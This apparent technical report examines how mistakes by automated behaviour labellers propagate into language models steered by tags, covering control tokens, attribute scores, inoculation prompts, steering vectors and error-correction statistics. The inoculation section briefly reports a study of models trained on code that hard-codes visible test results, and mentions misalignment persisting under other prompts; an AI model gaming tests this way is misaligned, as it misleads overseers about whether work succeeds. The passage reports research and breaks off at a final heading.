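# How errors in machine-made behaviour labels affect the language models conditioned on them

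## How one model's labels come to steer another

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Some of those documents are toxic, false or dangerous, and there are too many for people to sort by hand, so developers often use another program to label the behaviour in each passage as toxic or civil, sycophantic or frank, harmful or safe. They then include the labels in the language model's training so that people can later ask it for one kind of text and avoid the other. The labelling program makes mistakes, and the language model learns from those too. Statisticians have long studied such mistakes as measurement error, but little published work applies their results to language models.

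A program called the *labeller* reads a passage and assigns it a label, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Developers turn the label into a *tag*, which may be a special token, a number or an instruction, and attach it to the passage. They then train a second model, the *conditioned model*, on the tagged passages, and it learns what sort of text goes with each tag. After training, a user steers the model by supplying the tag for the behaviour they want. No step in this process uses the passage's *true behaviour*, meaning its behaviour as judged by careful human readers or the best available standard. If the labeller marks court testimony about an assault as toxic, the conditioned model learns to associate such testimony with the toxic tag.

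The pipeline has at least four versions, and a labelling mistake reaches the model somewhat differently in each.

### Control tokens in pretraining

Researchers had long marked documents with codes for style or source. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to unwanted behaviour throughout pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, and later systems build on its design. The team used three ready-made labellers. Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on online comments, estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic. Scrubadub detects personal information such as names and email addresses, and pycodestyle counts departures from the Python style guide. The team split documents into sentences, or lines for code, and placed a "good" token before those that scored well enough and a "bad" token before the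 rest. They left a random 1% unmarked, which slightly helped general ability. When generating text, they started with the good token and blocked the model from producing the bad one.

In small models with 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score across 4,096 samples was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for one trained with control tokens. Detoxify supplied both these scores and the training labels, so any systematic error it makes would affect both. Removing the worst documents also worked well, and did better than control tokens on code style, but it considerably reduced the model's general ability on two of the three tasks.

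The bad token seems to have covered much more than toxic text. The paper lists a toxicity threshold of 0.00056. If this is a probability, a sentence gets the bad token once Detoxify puts its chance of being toxic at about 1 in 1,800. Most such sentences are presumably harmless. The method still works, probably because users only ask for "good" text, and a strict threshold keeps toxic sentences out of that category, though it also excludes many harmless ones. Anyone who used the bad token, for example to produce toxic text for testing a filter, would probably get something much milder than the name suggests.

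In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tag only the passages that count as unsafe. Two labellers score each passage for harm from 0 to 5, and the team keeps the higher score to miss as little harm as possible. They then insert copies of a warning token at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of its length. Passages that count as safe get no token, so the model trains on a harmful passage that both labellers miss as if it were safe. To steer the model without the user typing the token, the program that generates text looks one token ahead along each candidate continuation and drops the half of the candidates in which the warning token is most probable.

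Their main result is a fall in attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Much of that fall is unrelated to tags, because the team also rewrote harmful pages as educational ones and added examples of refusals and moral lessons, and those changes alone lowered the rate to 20.0%. The warning token and the search built on it presumably account for most of the rest. Keeping only the safest text raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%, which is a reasonable argument for tagging harmful text rather than discarding it.

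A single token, or a pair, can control only one dimension of behaviour. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 844 features and feeds them to the model through a channel separate from the text. Its labeller is a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. The labeller processed every 128-token segment and recorded which components were active. When an automated attacker added text to the prompt to cancel the steering, the paper's 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its steering score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of similar size steered with written instructions, kept 26%.

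Nobody reads the passages in this version, and the features' names describe only loosely what the features do. When the team chose features for a target behaviour by matching descriptions, the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the combination they had fitted from examples (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41. A feature also counts as present if any of its components fires anywhere in the segment, which presumably leads to few misses and many false alarms.

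### Attribute scores in fine-tuning

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds the tag during fine-tuning, a shorter stage after pretraining that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The tag is a row of numbers. The team, at the chip maker Nvidia, started from 48,800 public conversations that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. They picked seven of these qualities, rescaled the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and trained a labeller to predict them from a prompt and its response. The labeller then rated 348,600 further conversations that had no such ratings, and the conditioned model learned to produce each response from the prompt and the response's numbers.

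When the model is used, a person sets the numbers. For the main test, the team set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions and gave the 43-billion-parameter version a total of 655.75 points, against 629.25 for ChatGPT 3.5. Training also has a second round, in which the conditioned model writes responses with quality set to 9, the same predictor labels them, and training resumes on the result. The predictor's errors can therefore enter the training data in both rounds.

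Dong and colleagues argue for using the predictor's labels over people's because crowd workers misread instructions and differ in how strict they are, and a predictor trained on many of them smooths this out. That is plausible for the quirks of individual raters, but if most raters share a mistake, the predictor learns it as the right answer. Some of the same researchers were warier of machine ratings in *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They found GPT-4's annotations hard to trust when no human had checked them, and engaged about 200 human annotators instead.

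A model may also miss its target even when its labels are correct. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM method does not explicitly make responses match the numbers a user requests, and describes a second version that adds a training step to do so. It can be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it ignores its labels or learned from wrong ones.

### Inoculation prompts

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting an unwanted trait to the training examples that show it, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams published the method in 2025 under the same title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French. When the training data included no instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak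 in Spanish" before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on cheating in programming tasks. They trained a model on answers that hard-code the result of a visible test, with an instruction asking for code that passes that test and fails on all other inputs. This model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without the instruction.

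Neither experiment needed a labeller to pick out the examples, because the experimenters had built the trait in. In ordinary data, someone has to find the affected examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (September 2026) studies a selective version in which a filter chooses which examples get the instruction, so the filter's errors change what the model is trained on. Missing an affected example is likely to do more harm, since the example then teaches the trait under the kind of ordinary prompt people will use. Attaching the instruction to clean examples seems less harmful. Wichers and colleagues did so on purpose and saw no significant loss on their main tasks, though the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

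*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained under an inoculating instruction still misbehaved under some other system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector needs no further training of the model. While a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, its activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the activations for pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and averaged the differences:

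*v* = average of (activations for the positive answer − activations for the negative answer)

They then added *v*, times a chosen multiplier, to the activations while the model wrote. In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (roughly, the one that accepts correction by developers) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

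The label here is the decision about which answer counts as positive. The pairs in this experiment differ by a single letter, A or B, after the same question, so most other differences cancel. Freely written examples can differ in many other ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a direction computed from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses, and warns that the direction may also capture differences in content or style.

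### Sensitivity, specificity and two kinds of error

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether exercise goes with a slower resting pulse, and asks 1,000 people on a form whether they exercise regularly. (The numbers are invented.) In truth 300 do, with an average pulse of 60 beats a minute, and 700 do not, with an average of 72. Some people answer wrongly:

| | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 270 | 30 |
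| Do not exercise | 140 | 560 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people who exercise that the form records as yes, which is 270 of 300, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people who don't exercise that it records as no, which is 560 of 700, or 80%. The *base rate*, the share of all people who exercise, is 30%. Someone who has only the forms sees 410 people who said yes, but 140 of them, or 34%, do not exercise. This share of wrong answers is the *contamination* of the yes group. The contamination of the no group is only 5%, the share of people in it who do exercise.

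If the wrong answers are unrelated to pulse, the yes group averages 64.1 and the no group 71.4. The difference shrinks from the true 12 beats to about 7.3 because each group contains people who belong in the other, an effect called *attenuation*.

Suppose instead that the 140 non-exercisers who said yes have doctors who keep warning them about their hearts, and that their pulse averages 86, while the average for all 700 non-exercisers stays at 72. Sensitivity and specificity don't change. But the yes group now averages 68.9 and the no group 68.1, so exercise appears to be linked to a slightly faster pulse.

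When a labeller judges passages rather than people, *random error* depends only on a passage's true behaviour, so every toxic passage has the same chance of being missed. *Content-dependent error* also depends on something else in the text, such as dialect or topic. Statisticians call these nondifferential and differential error. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines error as nondifferential when its rates do not vary with the outcome under study. In the clinic, that outcome is one number, the pulse. For a conditioned model, it is the whole text that the model learns to write, so the condition is much harder to meet.

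The shrunken pulse difference is a case of a classical result about regression. If a measurement equals the true value plus random noise, its estimated effect on an outcome equals the true effect times

ρ = variance of the true values ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the noise),

as *Reflection on modern methods* sets out. Noise with a quarter of the variance of the true values leaves 80% of the effect. A yes-or-no label does not fit the formula exactly, since a true yes can only err in one direction, but random errors shrink the effect there too, provided the labeller does better than chance.

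A tag is a predictor, because the conditioned model learns to predict text from it. Random error in an outcome makes an estimate less certain without shrinking it, so a larger sample helps (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, 2010, *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*). But random error in a predictor does shrink the estimate, and a larger sample only narrows the range around the wrong value. More training text from the same labeller should therefore not restore the lost effect.

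The rule that random error shrinks an effect holds when there is only one predictor. *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) used three studies of heart disease to show that when the analysis includes a second variable, random error can also inflate an effect. SteerLM conditions its model on seven numbers, so it is closer to that situation than a method that uses a single good or bad token.

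### A corrected estimate or a corrected model

Statisticians can often undo attenuation. A clinic that knew its form's error rates could work back from 7.3 beats to 12 without knowing which people had answered wrongly. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* makes the general point that knowing how the error behaves is enough to remove the bias from the estimate, although it does not recover the true values and the correction adds uncertainty.

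A developer cares about the *control range* of the model people actually use. This is the rate of the true behaviour under the bad tag minus the rate under the good tag, where 1 is perfect control and 0 is none. The developer might use the labeller's error rates to calculate how wide the range would have been with perfect labels, but the calculation doesn't change the model. If toxic sentences made up 2% of the text under the good tag in training, a model that has learned its data faithfully will still write them at about that rate when given that tag. To change the rate, the developer has to change the labels or the training.

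Steering vectors are a partial exception. If a labeller randomly swaps the labels of one pair in ten, the vector on average keeps its direction but loses a fifth of its length, because each swapped pair cancels a correct one. Multiplying the vector by 1.25 restores its length. These figures follow from the definition of a steering vector, and this report cites no experiment that confirms them. They also assume that the swaps are random. If the labeller mainly swaps pairs about medicine, the vector's direction shifts away from the behaviour as it appears in medical answers, and rescaling the vector cannot correct that.

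## Measuring the labeller's errors on a checked sample

A developer cannot work out a labeller's error rate from its labels alone. Someone has to take some of the labelled passages, determine the correct label for each, and count how many the labeller got wrong. Statisticians call these passages a *validation subsample*, and most methods of correcting for measurement error start from one.

### Drawing and checking the sample

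Measuring the labeller's errors begins with a written definition of the behaviour. A rubric for toxicity, for example, has to specify whether an insult quoted in a newspaper counts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement with the checked labels would be good enough. It also advises keeping the checked passages away from anyone who is still adjusting the labeller's prompt. Otherwise the prompt may become tailored to those passages and do worse on the rest.

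The developer then draws passages at random within each machine label, such as 500 that the labeller flagged and 500 that it did not. Drawing from the whole collection wastes effort when the behaviour is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that searches medical records for a disease affecting 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 patients would include about 10 who have the disease. If the algorithm found 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 60% to 99.5%.

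People checking the passages should not see the machine labels, which might sway them towards agreement. The graders in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) could see the output of the AI scanners under test, which probably made the scanners look better. But some flaws were difficult or impossible for people to find without that help. One compromise is for checkers to judge each passage blind, then look at the label and record any change of mind separately.

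The checks give the contamination of each tag directly. Sensitivity and specificity take one more step, because the sample contains far more flagged passages than the full collection does. If *f* is the share of all text that the labeller flags, *b* the contamination of the bad tag and *g* the contamination of the good tag, then

base rate = *f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *f*)*g*

sensitivity = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ base rate

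specificity = (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − base rate)

In an invented example from Bhasin and colleagues, an algorithm flags 100 patients and clears 1,000. Reviewers check 50 from each group and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the cleared ones. Scaled up to the full groups, that makes 98 flagged patients and 60 cleared patients with the disease, so the sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62%. Pooling the 100 checks without scaling them would give 49 out of 52, or 94%.

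Even that figure is uncertain, because it depends on three patients. The confidence interval for the share of cleared patients who have the disease runs from 2.1% to 16.2%, which would put sensitivity between about 38% and 82%. The paper gives a much narrower interval, 55% to 68%, which seems to understate the sampling error in those 50 checks.

### Why accuracy and kappa are not enough

Researchers often report a labeller's accuracy, the share of all its labels that are right, or Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for lucky agreement:

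κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Neither number separates misses from false alarms, which end up under different tags. Suppose three labellers each process 100,000 passages, of which 2,000 are toxic. (These figures are invented.)

| Labeller | Toxic passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged | Accuracy | Kappa | Contamination, good tag | Contamination, bad tag |
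|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 | 2.0% | no passages |
| Strict | 2,000 | 2,000 | 98% | 0.66 | 0% | 50% |
| Lenient | 1,000 | 0 | 99% | 0.66 | 1.0% | 0% |

The strict labeller is the best of the three for a developer who will only use the good tag, but the lenient one has higher accuracy and the two have the same kappa. A worse classifier can even receive a higher kappa when one class is much larger than the other, as Delgado and Tibau (2019) found in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*.

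Both numbers also depend on how the checkers chose their sample. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a language model's labels for psychological risks in chatbot conversations matched a human annotator's 92.4% of the time. The researchers had oversampled the rare positive cases, and they note that the figure therefore does not describe accuracy across all conversations. *The As-If Machine* (2026) handles this well by separately reporting agreement on 100 of the 200 survey responses its researchers checked, which they drew at random from the full set. Those 100 contained only 9 to 13 positive cases per rater, so the estimates from them were imprecise.

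### How many checks a rare error needs

If an error occurs at rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a checker who finds no errors in *n* checks can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect.

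To show that fewer than 0.1% of the passages under the good tag are mislabelled, checkers have to read about 3,000 of them and find no errors. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours. If they find one error, they need about 4,700 checks in total, and if they find two, about 6,300.

A labeller that meets the standard can still fail the test. If the true contamination is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 checks find 1.5 errors on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%. Contamination must be as low as about 0.01% for the developer to have a three-in-four chance of finding no errors. The bad tag is usually much easier to assess because its contamination tends to be large, and 400 checks will measure it to within about 5 percentage points.

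The rule also assumes that checkers notice every error. Mohl and colleagues wanted to show that no more than 5% of transcripts were flawed, which would take 60 clean checks under the rule. They assumed that human graders catch 80% of flaws, so they asked for 75 clean checks instead. The same adjustment raises 3,000 checks to 3,750.

Developers can save some effort by using the labeller's score as well as its label, and checking more passages where the labeller was unsure. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, did this when they used a model to find crashes involving pregnant people among five million Texas police reports. They grouped a sample by the model's stated probability, had people check it without seeing the model's answers, and then weighted the results to represent the full set of reports.

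The weights can make the estimate depend heavily on one passage. Suppose 50,000 unflagged passages score just below the threshold and 950,000 score far below it, and checkers read 1,000 from each group. Each error they find counts as 50 passages in the first group and 950 in the second, so a single error in the second group is enough to put the estimated contamination at 0.095%. Any error found in such a large group deserves a second reading.

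### An audit of the SafeLM classifier

Few teams have published checks on a labeller that shaped a model's pretraining. One such check covers SafeLM, a classifier from the *Safety Pretraining* project that scores documents for harm from 0 to 5. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used SafeLM to choose documents for a different intervention, in which a language model adds a short moral reflection to the text. The model added reflections to every document that scored 3 or more and to an equal amount of text from lower-scoring documents. SafeLM gave 2.7% of documents a 3, 1.0% a 4 and 1.0% a 5, the score for severe harm.

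The team then had some of the flagged documents scored again, and most of the scores fell. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the second scoring confirmed 2.7% and put 61% at 0 or 1, which the team counts as benign. It lowered 85% of the scores of 3 and 98% of the scores of 4. Typical false alarms were website registration records, piracy keywords, spam, chemical safety sheets and source code.

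Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, did the second scoring. Six authors also reviewed data by hand, but they judged the added reflections rather than the classifier's scores. Some of the disagreement, such as a drop from 4 to 3, may therefore just mean that Claude scores more leniently. Leniency is a much less likely explanation when a "severe" document is a registration record.

Minder and colleagues do not report what share of the flagged documents were not harmful, but their figures put limits on it. They count a document as harmful if it scores at least 3, so any 3 that Claude scored lower falls below the threshold, as does any 5 that Claude scored 0 or 1. Weighted by the share of documents at each original score, these two groups make up about 62% of everything flagged, so at least that share was not harmful if Claude's scores are right. The share could be as high as about 90% if every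 4 and 5 that Claude scored lower also fell below 3.

The team reports that it did not check any documents below the threshold. Within the flagged set, the classifier rarely scored too low, since only 3 of 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4 moved up to severe when checked. But the other 95.3% of the collection could contain many harmful documents or very few. If 0.1% of those documents are harmful, the classifier's sensitivity is between about 83% and 95%. If 1% are harmful, it is between about 32% and 65%. A random sample of a few thousand unflagged documents would narrow these ranges considerably.

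The team had reason to tolerate false alarms, because adding a reflection to a harmless document does little harm, while a harmful document that the classifier misses may get no reflection. If the team used a tag instead of a reflection, false alarms would also change what the model learns the tag to mean.

### Language models' mistakes have a pattern

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared a language model's labelling errors with random ones. They had Llama-3-70b sort sentences into nine classes by the relation between two nouns in each, such as cause and effect. It got roughly half wrong. They also took the correct labels and changed half of them at random.

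The random errors affected every class about equally and were spread evenly over the wrong answers. Llama did much worse on some classes than on others, and it tended to confuse classes that really are similar. Other language models made similar mistakes.

The difference affected training. BERT, a small language model that the team trained as a classifier, reached 65% accuracy with the randomly altered labels, only 50% of which were correct, and 52% with Llama's labels. GPT-4o labelled more accurately than Llama, getting about 57% of sentences right, but BERT still reached only 59% with its labels.

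The likely reason is that random errors still leave the right answer as the most common one. If half of a class's labels are spread evenly over eight wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only about 6% of the labels, while the right answer keeps 50%. A language model that misreads a certain kind of sentence tends to misread it the same way each time, so the wrong answer becomes the most common one for that kind of sentence. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports the same tendency in another setting, where language models' errors were concentrated on a few plausible alternatives.

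Even when a labeller only chooses between good and bad, its errors can be concentrated in certain kinds of text. If medical passages make up a twentieth of the text and the rest is clean, an overall contamination of 1% means 20% contamination among the medical passages. So checkers should record the topic, source and dialect of each passage, and the developer should estimate contamination separately for any group that matters. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so this requires checking many more passages.

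An error rate also applies only to the exact version of the labeller it was measured on. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, repeatedly asked language models which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Restructuring the question's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Saying that a famous investor, rather than an unknown person, backed one of the plans moved them by about 13 points. When the team asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times, the probability it gave to the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Five of the six models they compared chose the first plan at least 75% of the time, and the sixth chose it 15% of the time.

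The largest shift, 85 points, came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder, which arguably changes the question. All these results come from a single pair of texts, using models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows which plan was better, so the results measure how unstable the labels are rather than how wrong. A labeller deciding whether a passage contains a slur would presumably be steadier. Still, a developer who changes the labeller's prompt, model or threshold has no reason to assume that the old error rates hold. Checking the stored labels that the conditioned model will train on is also safer than rerunning the labeller for the check.

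### When the checker is wrong too

Human checkers also make mistakes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images. The effect of checkers' mistakes on the estimates depends on whether the checker and the labeller err on the same cases.

Foody simulates a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, applied to 1,000 cases of which 100 are positive. A checker who is right 90% of the time then assesses it. The table gives the true values and what the checker would find, with contamination calculated from Foody's counts:

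| | True value | Checker errs independently | Checker shares the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Contamination, bad tag | 69% | 65% | 35% |
| Contamination, good tag | 2.7% | 12% | 1.4% |

Independent mistakes by the checker make the good tag look more than four times as contaminated as it is, because most of the apparent misses are harmless cases that the checker wrongly called positive. The overstatement grows as real errors get rarer. A checker who wrongly objects to 1% of harmless passages will report about 30 errors in 3,000 passages that contain none. A second person should therefore re-read every passage that the first objects to. This removes false objections but does not catch errors that the first checker overlooked.

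When the mistakes are independent and the checker's own error rates are known, a simple formula removes their effect:

true contamination = (apparent contamination − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

Here *s* is the share of real cases of the behaviour that the checker recognises, and *a* is the share of other passages that it wrongly counts as cases. For the good tag in the table, *s* is 90% and *a* is 10%, so the apparent 12.2% becomes 2.2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.7%, the correct figure. This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rafe and Das used to correct their model's count of crashes.

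The formula fails when the checker and the classifier make the same mistakes. It turns the apparent 1.4% into about −11%, which is obviously wrong because a rate can't be negative. If they shared fewer mistakes, the result could be wrong but believable. Foody's case is extreme, because every mistake the checker makes is one the classifier also makes. But *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a correlation of 0.4 between two tests, among people who have the disease, is enough to make a sensitivity of 80% look like 96%.

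A serious drawback of using one language model to check another is that their errors tend to be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and by the same arithmetic even an unlimited number would provide less than five independent ones. Choosing a checker from another company may not help much, since the errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

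Errors shared by Claude and the classifier can't explain the false alarms in the SafeLM audit, because the two models disagreed on those documents. Shared errors would matter much more in a check of the unflagged documents. If both models labelled a harmful document as harmless, the audit would count that label as correct and so undercount the misses.

Human checkers can share a labeller's errors too. In *The As-If Machine*, the language model agreed more closely with the rater who had adapted the coding instructions into its prompt than with the other rater. The prompt may well have included that rater's reading of the rubric, along with any misreading. At least one checker should therefore have had no part in building the labeller.

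With several checkers, a developer can also use a latent class model, a statistical method that treats the true behaviour as unknown and estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement. The simplest versions assume that errors are independent. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that this assumption biased the results when it was false, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did. The paper recommends a version that allows for shared errors, which lost little precision in the simulations.

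## Calculating how much control random errors remove

Before training a model, a developer who knows a labeller's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how well its tags will control the model. The calculation assumes that the labeller's errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on a passage's true behaviour. The examples use invented numbers, and only experiments with deliberately wrong labels can show how closely real models follow the calculation.

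The calculation also assumes that the conditioned model learns its training data perfectly. Given a tag and no other text, such a model writes each kind of passage as often as that kind appeared under the tag in training. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) made the same point in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* about a type of image generator conditioned on class labels. The best possible generator trained on mislabelled pictures reproduces the mixture of classes found under each label, so it sometimes draws a class other than the one requested.

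### From error rates to the control range

Let *p* be the base rate and *q* the share of all passages that the labeller flags. The flagged passages include most of the true cases and some of the others:

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The true behaviour rate under each tag is the number of true cases with that tag, divided by everything with that tag:

rate under the bad tag = sensitivity × *p* ÷ *q*

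rate under the good tag = (1 − sensitivity) × *p* ÷ (1 − *q*)

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic. For instance, *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* uses it to estimate the chance that people recorded as exposed to a weedkiller were actually exposed.

The control range is the difference between the two rates, which over a common denominator is

control range = *p* × (sensitivity − *q*) ÷ *q*(1 − *q*)

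Substituting the formula for *q* turns (sensitivity − *q*) into (1 − *p*) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which gives

control range = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *q*(1 − *q*)

The part in brackets depends only on the labeller. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that flags harmless passages as often as toxic ones. At 0, both tags cover the same mixture of text. Thekumparampil and colleagues point out that many different true distributions would then produce the same labelled data, so nobody can recover the difference from the labels alone. The rest of the formula compares the base rate with the share flagged. It equals 1 when the labeller flags exactly as many passages as actually show the behaviour, even if some of the flags are wrong.

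A developer with a checked sample can calculate the control range without the formula by subtracting the contamination of the bad tag and the contamination of the good tag from 1. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) credits this form to a 1973 paper by Aigner on regression. Random errors multiply the true difference between two groups by this amount. In the clinic's exercise survey, the multiplier was 1 − 0.34 − 0.05, or 0.61, so the difference of 12 beats shrank to 7.3. For a conditioned model, the outcome is the behaviour itself, so the true difference is 1 and the multiplier is the control range.

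### One labeller at two base rates

Suppose a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 100,000 passages from each of two collections. In one collection, 50% of the passages are toxic, and in the other, 1% are.

| | 50% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic passages flagged | 45,000 | 900 |
| Toxic passages missed | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 2,500 | 4,950 |
| Harmless passages left unflagged | 47,500 | 94,050 |
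| Toxic share under the bad tag | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Toxic share under the good tag | 9.5% | 0.11% |
| Control range | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The labeller has the same error rates in both collections, but the second contains 99,000 harmless passages and only 1,000 toxic ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the labeller puts the bad tag on about 4,950 harmless passages, so most of the passages with that tag are harmless.

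Farahat found the same pattern in LinkedIn job postings that a language model had sorted into remote and on-site work. Among the group of postings where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 on-site jobs as remote, but it flagged just 26 postings in all, so 38% of the flagged postings were wrong. Where remote work was most common, only 7% of the flagged postings were wrong, but missed remote jobs made up 26% of the unflagged postings. These error rates were measured against the employer's own entry. When Farahat audited the postings' text, 86% of the apparent false alarms turned out to be remote jobs with a wrong entry, so the true error rate in the flagged groups was much lower.

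When a behaviour is rare, raising specificity widens the control range more than raising sensitivity does. In the 1% collection, perfect sensitivity would raise the control range only from 0.15 to 0.17, while raising specificity from 95% to 99.5% would raise it to 0.64. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* reaches an equivalent conclusion about vaccination records, where specificity matters more if few people are vaccinated and sensitivity matters more if most are.

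But developers may not want a wide control range, since most will only ever use the good tag. In the 1% collection, that tag already cuts toxic output from 1% to 0.11%. The improvement in specificity would only lower this to 0.10%, whereas perfect sensitivity would lower it to zero.

Suppose the developer lowers the labeller's threshold so that it catches 99% of toxic passages but also flags 30% of harmless ones. In the 1% collection, only 3.2% of the text under the bad tag is then toxic, and the control range falls to 0.03. But the toxic share under the good tag also falls, to 0.014%, about a seventh of what it was. The very strict threshold that Korbak and colleagues used with Detoxify probably had a similar effect. Reports on such a model should give the rate under each tag, because the control range alone would make the model look almost uncontrollable.

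### Errors change whole outputs

A toxic share of 15% under the bad tag could mean that every output is slightly toxic, or that 15 outputs in 100 are fully toxic and the other 85 are harmless. A model that has learned its data perfectly produces the mixture of toxic and harmless outputs. This follows from how it chooses each *token*, the word or piece of a word that it writes next:

P(next token | tag, text so far) =
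P(next token | toxic passage, text so far) × P(toxic passage | tag, text so far)
\+ P(next token | harmless passage, text so far) × P(harmless passage | tag, text so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The tag appears only in the probabilities that the passage is toxic or harmless because, when errors are random, it carries no other information about the text. Researchers often call these probabilities the model's *belief* about what kind of passage it is writing. The belief starts as the shares of toxic and harmless passages among those with the tag, and every token then changes it.

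In the 1% collection, the good tag covers 100 toxic passages and 94,050 harmless ones. Suppose that some aggressive opening phrase begins 20% of toxic passages but only 0.02% of harmless ones. Under the good tag, the phrase then begins about 20 toxic passages and 19 harmless ones. The model will rarely write the phrase, but once it does, the probability that the passage is toxic rises from 0.11% to about 52%. A few more words of the same kind make toxicity nearly certain, and the model then continues as a toxic passage would, even though the good tag is still in place. An ordinary opening lowers the probability instead.

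A toxic share of 0.11% means one fully toxic output in about 940. The average toxicity score may look excellent, and a tester would have to read about 2,800 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Something similar happens in diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* that when label errors are random, each step of a model trained on the noisy labels is a weighted average of the steps for the true classes, with weights that depend on the picture so far. In an illustration with two classes and 20% contamination, the weights were close to 80% and 20% while the picture was mostly noise, but near the end almost all the weight fell on one class.

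Na and colleagues and Thekumparampil and colleagues both found that wrong labels made the generated pictures look worse, in addition to sometimes producing the wrong class. The mixture calculation does not predict the drop in quality, since a perfect copy of mislabelled pictures would look as good as the originals. The drop probably occurs because real models learn the mixture imperfectly. A language model might likewise produce some outputs that are partly toxic or confused.

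### How a prompt competes with a tag

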